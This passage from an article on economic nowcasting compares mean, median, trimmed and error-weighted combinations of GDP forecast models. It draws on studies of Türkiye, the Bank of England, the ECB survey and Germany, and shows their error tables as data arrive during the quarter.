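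Armstrong describes a medical study by Winkler and Poses that used two-step pooling with means. Doctors estimated the survival chances of 231 intensive-care patients. There were 23 interns but only four doctors in each of three more senior groups, so a plain average would have given the interns about two thirds of the weight. Winkler and Poses averaged each group first and then averaged the groups. Using all four groups instead of one lowered the mean squared error of the probabilities by 12%. This supports combining different groups, but it doesn't show how much better two steps were than a plain average of all 35 doctors.

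A forecaster can look for near-copies without waiting for official figures. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* measures the diversity of two models by the average squared gap between their forecasts. In the running example, this average is 0.125 for two unrelated models, twice the specific variance, so their nowcasts typically differ by about 0.35 points. Two models whose nowcasts rarely differ by more than 0.05 points are practically the same model.

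### When another model makes the nowcast worse

A new model can also be too inaccurate to help. Let S be the specific variance of the N models already in the pool and S′ that of the newcomer, whose specific error is independent of theirs. Adding it lowers the MSE of the mean only if

S′ < (2 + 1/N) · S

For a pool of six, the limit is about 2.2 times the usual specific variance. In the running example, a seventh model would help as long as its MAE was below about 0.434, which is 15% above that of the others. Even a fairly poor model can improve the mean, provided that the other models don't share its errors.

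The models in some pools differ much more in accuracy. *The Accuracy of Short-Term Forecast Combinations* (Granziera, Luu and St-Amant, 2013) tested models that the Bank of Canada had used for GDP. Just before the official release, the models' RMSEs ranged from 0.73 to about 2.79 points at an annual rate. An equal-weight average of the best and worst models would be less accurate than the best alone, whatever the correlation between their errors.

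Adding one bad model does limited damage to the median. Suppose a seventh model gives an absurdly high nowcast every quarter. This would make the mean useless, but the median would always be the fourth-lowest of the six sensible nowcasts, and its MAE would rise from 0.332 to about 0.337. Removing one of the six good models causes the same loss of accuracy.

A more serious problem for the median arises when most of the models are uninformative, as in the German test of single-indicator models. Their errors aren't independent, because they all miss the same news.

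#### Keeping only the best tenth

Samuels and Sekkel (2013), in *Forecasting with Many Models*, built 126 US models, each using one economic or financial indicator and past values of the target. They forecast five series, including GDP and payroll employment, up to a year ahead. At each date they ranked the models by their errors over the previous 20 quarters, dropped the worst and averaged the forecasts from the rest.

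For the forecasts a year ahead, keeping about 10% of the models worked best. That gave an MSE around 25% lower than the mean of all 126 did, or an RMSE about 13% lower. The best three alone were usually too few. The gains were much larger before 1985 than in the calmer years that followed. Samuels and Sekkel chose 10% after seeing these results, so a forecaster who had to choose the share in advance might have gained less.

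They also used a statistical test, the model confidence set, to choose how many models to keep. It tests whether all the models are equally accurate, drops the worst if they are not, and repeats until it can no longer reject equal accuracy. Attolico used the same test to choose which models to combine for Singapore. In the US data, the gains from this method depended less on the significance level than the fixed rule's gains depended on the share of models kept.

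In Samuels and Sekkel's simulations with 50 indicators, dropping models helped most when a few indicators carried most of the information. There is no reason to expect a gain when all the indicators are equally useful, and a lab that has already chosen six equations for their fit is closer to that case. Samuels and Sekkel tested only means and weighted means, but dropping uninformative models could well help the median more, because a minority of informative models has so little influence on it.

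#### Averaging three or four forecasters

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, found that a smaller number worked best. They used forecasts of euro-area growth, made about six to eight months ahead by 23 regular participants in a European Central Bank survey. In each quarter from the end of 2000 to the end of 2016, they averaged the forecasts of the participants with the lowest errors over the previous 20 quarters, or over all available quarters when there were fewer than 20.

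| Forecasters averaged | RMSE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 1.43 |
| All 23 | 1.50 |

Averaging three or four forecasters gave an RMSE 6% lower than averaging all 23. The RMSE varied so little between two and six forecasters that the exact number hardly matters. None of these improvements on the full average was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.14 or more. When Diebold and Shin chose the number of forecasters each quarter from past results alone, up to six, the RMSE was 1.44. About a third of the gain therefore depended on knowing the best number in advance.

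Three was too few for the US models but enough for the professional forecasters, probably because each forecaster already draws on many indicators. A model with one indicator uses much less information, so an average needs more of these models to cover the economy.

These results are also about means. The row labelled "Median" in Diebold and Shin's tables, with an RMSE of 1.53, gives the error of the forecaster who ranked in the middle for accuracy, not the error of the median forecast.

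Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, come closer to testing a robust rule on a reduced pool. They started with the nine methods used in the best combination in the M4 competition, a later contest of the same kind, and removed those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors. A trimmed mean of the remaining methods was almost as accurate as the original combination.

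### The missing test for the median

No nowcasting study appears to have varied the number of models and measured how the error of their median changed. Assunção and Fernandes always used six equations, drawn from a pool of more than thirty. The running example suggests that the median of thirty equally good models with independent specific errors would have had an MAE only about 0.01 points lower than the median of six, a difference that a test of 72 quarters could easily miss.

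The closest evidence comes from finance. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) compares pools of 27, 14 and 6 models that forecast the size of rare, large investment losses. Both the mean and the median became slightly less accurate as the pool shrank. However, some models were removed between the pools of 27 and 14 because they were similar to better ones. This selection may partly explain why accuracy fell so little, and removing 13 models at random might have reduced accuracy more.

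The median of a small pool of models can also do well. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts in the M4 competition, according to Wang and colleagues. The median of four forecasts is the mean of the middle two, so it is also a trimmed mean.

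## How does the comparison change as data arrive during the quarter?

The common error and the model-specific errors change in size as statistical offices publish more of the quarter's data. A pool that works well just before the GDP release may therefore work badly three months earlier.

### One quarter, release by release

Türkiye publishes GDP unusually late, about 150 days after the quarter begins, so the stages of data arrival are easy to tell apart. *Big Data Information and Nowcasting* (Barlas, Guler Mert and colleagues, 2021) lists the announcement dates of the main monthly series. The table converts them into days since the start of the quarter, counting 30 days to a month.

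| | First month's figure | Second month's | Third month's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business confidence | 26 | 56 | 86 |
| Survey of purchasing managers | 31 | 61 | 91 |
| Bank loans | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Industrial production | 73 | 103 | 133 |
| Car sales, exports and imports | 75 | 105 | 135 |
| Employment | 102 | 132 | after GDP |

On the first day, a forecaster has no data on the quarter, and the previous quarter's GDP is not yet available. By day 60 there are two months of business confidence and one survey of purchasing managers, but no production, sales or trade figures. At day 90, a forecaster using an equation with industrial production still has to estimate two of the quarter's three months, and at day 120 one month.

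In Britain, the Office for National Statistics also publishes GDP monthly. Moreira (2025), in *Nowcasting GDP at the Bank of England*, sets out a typical quarter. The first survey arrives around day 20 and the previous quarter's GDP around day 40. GDP for the first month follows at day 70 and for the second at day 100. GDP for the third month and the quarterly figure come out together at day 130.

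Monthly GDP leaves much less of quarterly growth to forecast than other indicators do, because quarterly growth is a weighted sum of monthly growth rates. Schumacher's weights for month-on-month growth, divided by three, are 1, ⅔ and ⅓ for the quarter's first, second and third months. Suppose a forecaster's errors about the missing months are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With all three months missing, the error in quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(1 + 4/9 + 1/9), or 0.37 points. This falls to 0.22 points once the first month is published and to 0.10 once the second is.

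### What the calendar should do to the errors

Early in the quarter, every model lacks the same information. If a strike halts production in the third month, no nowcast made in the first month can include it, so all the models share a common error. Suppose this common error has a standard deviation of 0.50 points and each model's specific error has a standard deviation of 0.20. With five models and normal errors, the mean nowcast has an MAE of 0.405 and the median has an MAE of 0.408. The choice between them hardly matters, provided the models are about equally good at filling in the missing months.

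Midway through the release calendar, some models use hard data (official figures on actual activity) while others still rely on surveys. Suppose the first production figure is weak. Two models that use it give 0.0% and 0.1%, while three survey models stay at 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The mean is 0.3% and the median is 0.4%. If growth turns out to be 0.1%, the median is further off than the mean because it follows the majority, and the two better-informed models were a minority. But the production figure could be a fluke, in which case the median is the safer choice.

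Late in the quarter, most of the data have arrived and the models' nowcasts should be close together. The mean and the median are then nearly equal, unless one indicator distorts the nowcasts of the models that use it, as gold imports distorted GDPNow's in early 2025.

This is only reasoning, and the studies support some of it better than the rest.

### Five dates in Türkiye

Barlas and colleagues nowcast Turkish year-on-year growth at the end of each of the five months before the GDP release. They used 13 indicators, including daily card spending and company payments from the bank Garanti BBVA. The five models in their pool were a factor model, a Bayesian VAR and three bridge equations. One bridge equation was an ordinary linear regression. Another used a random forest, which averages many separately grown decision trees, and the third used gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time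 to correct the earlier ones.

Besides the mean and the median, the comparison includes two sets of weights based on recent errors. Error weights are inversely proportional to a model's recent MAE. Rank weights are inversely proportional to its rank, which gives the best of five models 44% of the weight and the worst 9%.

The team revised its methods before publishing the study in a journal (Barlas and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the journal version's MAEs, in percentage points, for the 13 quarters from the third quarter of 2017 to the third quarter of 2020.

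| | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 2.09 | 2.24 | 1.86 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Bayesian VAR | 2.07 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| Linear bridge equation | 2.09 | 2.29 | 1.74 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Random forest | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.15 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Median | 1.80 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
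| Error weights | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.53 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Rank weights | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.38 |

At days 30 and 90, all four combinations beat the single model that turned out to be best. At day 60 only the rank-weighted combination did, by just 0.01 points. At day 120 the linear bridge equation beat every combination, and at day 150 it tied with the mean. To use the best single model at every date, a forecaster would have had to switch from one tree-based model to the other, back again, and then to the linear equation.

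The mean's error fell most between days 60 and 90, when the previous quarter's GDP and the first production figure arrive. With daily updates, the mean nowcast improved most on day 73, when industrial production was released. The bank data improved the nowcasts for about the first 45 days and made little difference after that.

The mean's MAE fell by only 0.09 points in the last two months before the release. Soybilgen and Yazgan (2018), in *Nowcasting the New Turkish GDP*, similarly found that data released after the end of the quarter added no predictive power in 2012–2016. In the Portuguese test, too, more than half of the fall in MAE between days 0 and 100 came between days 30 and 60.

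In the Turkish results, the mean's MAE was 16% below the average of the five models' MAEs at day 30, 13% below at day 60, and 14% to 18% below at the later dates. If the models had shared more of their error at the start, combining them should have helped less then, so these results don't support the idea that common error dominates early on.

The mean and the median did not converge as data arrived. The mean was more accurate by 0.07 points at day 30 and by 0.15 at day 150, and the two were tied at day 90. But a single quarter could account for the gap at day 150. The reported differences in both the MAE and the RMSE would arise if the two methods were equally accurate in twelve of the thirteen quarters, and in the other the mean missed by 3.2 points and the median by 5.1.

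The mean's advantage over the median may well come from the second quarter of 2020, when GDP fell by 10.3% on the year. Gradient boosting captured the fall in its last nowcast, which would have pulled the mean closer to the outcome than the median. The team considers the mean the safest of the four combinations but warns that many of the differences are small and probably not statistically significant.

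### When most of the models fill the gaps in the same way

The 2021 preprint reported much worse results for the median early in the quarter. Its combinations cover only ten quarters, from the second quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2020. (The printed start date is 2008, evidently a misprint, because the nowcasts begin in 2016.)

| MAE in the preprint | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 150 |
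|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 2.01 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Bayesian VAR | 2.16 | 2.65 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| Linear bridge equation | 4.37 | 3.40 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Random forest | 3.18 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.06 | 1.77 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.20 | 2.69 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 1.75 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 2.03 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Median | 3.29 | 2.40 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Error weights | 2.53 | 1.95 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
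| Rank weights | 2.30 | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

At day 30, the factor model beat every combination. At day 60, every combination except the median beat the best single model, and at day 90 all the combinations did. At days 120 and 150, the simple and weighted combinations performed about equally well.

The median probably did poorly at day 30 because three of the five models, the bridge equations, depended heavily on projections of missing months. In the preprint, these equations projected each indicator with its own autoregression, while the factor model and the VAR used the links between indicators. When three of five models miss badly in the same direction, the median is the least wrong of the three. Its MAE of 3.29 was close to the 3.18 of the random forest, the most accurate bridge equation at that date. Rank weights did better because they gave about two thirds of the total weight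 to the two models with the best recent records.

The journal version replaces the autoregressions with richer models, using a different type for each bridge equation. Both versions report single-model MAEs for the same 19 quarters (2016Q1 to 2020Q3), so the effect of the change is easy to see.

| | Day 30, preprint | Day 30, journal | Day 150, preprint | Day 150, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bridge equation | 3.46 | 1.86 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
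| Random forest | 2.60 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gradient boosting | 3.13 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

At day 30, the new method of filling gaps cut the errors by between a third and almost a half. The median's MAE fell from 3.29 to 1.80, although some of that drop comes from the different sample of quarters. By day 150 few gaps remained, and the new method hardly changed the errors.

Early in the quarter, the method of projecting missing months can affect a median nowcast more than the choice of equations does. The Portuguese lab's equations all share the same projections, so the projection method matters most for its nowcast at day 0.

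### The Bank of England's changing weights

The Bank of England used to run three nowcasting models, each suited to a different stage of the calendar, and its staff had to reconsider how much to trust each one after every data release. Its newer system automates much of that judgement. Moreira calls it staggered-combination MIDAS, because it combines MIDAS regressions in two stages:

1. Nine regressions each relate quarterly GDP growth to one survey indicator, such as firms' output or new orders. For monthly surveys, a smooth curve sets the weights on the last six months.
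2. A tenth regression uses the latest five monthly GDP growth rates. It estimates each coefficient freely, so that late in the quarter the coefficients can approach the adding-up weights above.
3. The system combines the nine survey nowcasts into one "soft" nowcast. Each survey's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of its squared errors over the past eight quarters, with older errors counting slightly less.
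4. The final nowcast is φ · soft + (1 − φ) · hard, where "hard" is the nowcast from monthly GDP. Least squares picks the φ between 0 and 1 that would have worked best in past quarters at the same stage of the calendar.

The system re-estimates all these coefficients and weights at each stage. For the last quarter of 2024, the weight on monthly GDP rose from zero at 180 days before the release to about 20% at 90 days, 50% at 60 days and 90% at 30 days.

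Moreira explains such shifts with the formula that Bates and Granger derived in 1969. If the hard and soft nowcasts have error standard deviations of σₕ and σₛ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the hard nowcast is

(σₛ² − ρσₛσₕ) / (σₛ² + σₕ² − 2ρσₛσₕ)

Suppose that early in the quarter σₕ is 0.5, σₛ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.8. The best weight on the hard nowcast is then zero, because it adds nothing useful to the surveys. If σₕ later falls to 0.15, σₛ to 0.30 and ρ to 0.3, the best weight rises to 89%. Equal weights are best only when the two nowcasts are equally accurate.

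#### How accurate it was

Moreira tested the system on 2005–2019, using the data as they stood on each date. Its RMSE was about 0.4 points at 180 days before the release, 0.3 at 90 days and just over 0.1 at 30 days. These figures exclude two quarters in which heavy snow (at the end of 2010) and the extra bank holiday for the Queen's Jubilee (in 2012) distorted the third month. Two months of GDP data can't reveal a shock in the third, so even a late forecast can occasionally miss by well over 0.1 points.

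The table shows the RMSE of the Bank's system divided by the RMSE of each of two simpler pools that had the same data. A value below 1 means the Bank's system was more accurate.

| Days before release | Relative to pooled MIDAS | Relative to pooled bridge equations |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Pooled MIDAS uses the same ten regressions but combines them in a single step, with weights based on past squared errors. It was as accurate as the two-stage system until 90 days before the release. At 30 days, the two-stage system's RMSE was 42% lower, a highly significant difference. This is strong evidence that treating all models alike can limit the contribution of those with better information.

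Pooled MIDAS fails late in the quarter, even though it gives accurate models more weight, because there are nine survey equations and only one monthly GDP regression. If the monthly GDP regression has a third of each survey equation's RMSE, it gets nine times the weight of each survey, so the nine surveys together still have half the total weight. They would have 90% in an equal-weight mean. The median of the ten nowcasts would usually be the midpoint of two survey nowcasts.

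Moreira did not test an unweighted mean or a median of all ten forecasts. Among the nine survey models, which are similar, weights based on past errors lowered the RMSE by only 3–4% compared with a simple average. The weighting between the surveys and monthly GDP mattered a great deal.

The pooled bridge equations almost matched the system at 30 days. Each equation combines one survey with past values of monthly GDP, the decisive indicator. A forecaster who prefers simple rules can get much of the benefit by putting the best hard data into every equation before combining the forecasts. The Portuguese lab does something similar with industrial production and cement sales. The drawback is a larger common error when the shared indicator is misleading.

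#### A shock too large for surveys

The pandemic was an extreme case of one model having more information than the rest. In most business surveys, firms report whether output rose, fell or stayed the same, so the surveys can't measure how far it fell. The Bank stopped using the system at the time, but Moreira later calculated that its final nowcast would have been −22.5% for the quarter when British GDP fell by 20.4%, and 13.6% for the rebound of 15.5%.

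If the nine survey equations had each produced nowcasts of a fall between 1% and 4%, the median of all ten nowcasts would also have been in that range. A median limits the effect of a single absurd-looking nowcast, even when that nowcast is nearly right, as it would have been here.

The contrast with Türkiye, where the error hardly fell after day 90, comes largely from the data. British monthly GDP measures the same thing as the target, while industrial production covers only part of the economy. The Turkish test also used revised figures. Heinisch and Scheufele (2018), in *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, warn that testing on final data may understate how much weight surveys deserve relative to hard data. The Bank's test avoids that problem by using archived figures.

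### A German pool of 273 indicators

Drechsel and Scheufele (2011), in *A comparison of bottom-up approaches and direct forecasts of German GDP*, used a much larger pool, with one small model for each of 273 indicators. They nowcast German GDP growth nine times per quarter, from the first day of the quarter until shortly before the release, which at the time came 45 days after the quarter ended. The pseudo-real-time test covers 2004 to the third quarter of 2010.

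The table gives RMSEs for forecasts made at the beginning of each month, relative to an autoregression. Mallows weights minimize the combination's squared errors over past quarters, with a penalty for models with many coefficients. The "selected model" is the one with the best Akaike criterion, which is closely related to BIC.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
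| Mean | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.972 | 0.923 | 0.883 |
| Mallows weights | 1.202 | 1.167 | 0.814 | 0.952 | 0.748 |
| Selected model | 1.564 | 1.537 | 1.428 | 1.452 | 1.431 |

These numbers come from a preliminary draft of *Bottom-up or Direct?* (Drechsel and Scheufele, 2012), so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

In the draft, the mean was barely better than the autoregression until the quarter was over, and its lead was statistically significant only in the last three of the nine rounds. New data didn't always improve the mean's relative RMSE, which rose from 0.951 at the start of the second month to 0.995 in the middle of that month, when the previous quarter's GDP became available. In Kuzin and colleagues' earlier German test, the mean of all models improved from month to month.

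Mallows weights were about 20% less accurate than the mean in the first month and 15% more accurate in the fifth. This fits the British evidence that unequal weights become useful once some indicators are much more informative about the quarter than others. But the improvement was erratic, and Drechsel and Scheufele tried several other weighting schemes, so a forecaster might not have picked this one in advance. Selecting a single model did worse than the autoregression at every date.

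The study has no results for the median. The median would probably have reacted even less than the mean to the few informative series, because many of the 273 indicators are only loosely related to GDP.

Drechsel and Scheufele also nowcast the parts of GDP separately. The indicators worked very well for industrial output, but no combination beat the autoregression for private consumption, which made up about 58% of German GDP. If none of the indicators tracks consumption, every model will miss an unexpected change in household spending, even just before the release.
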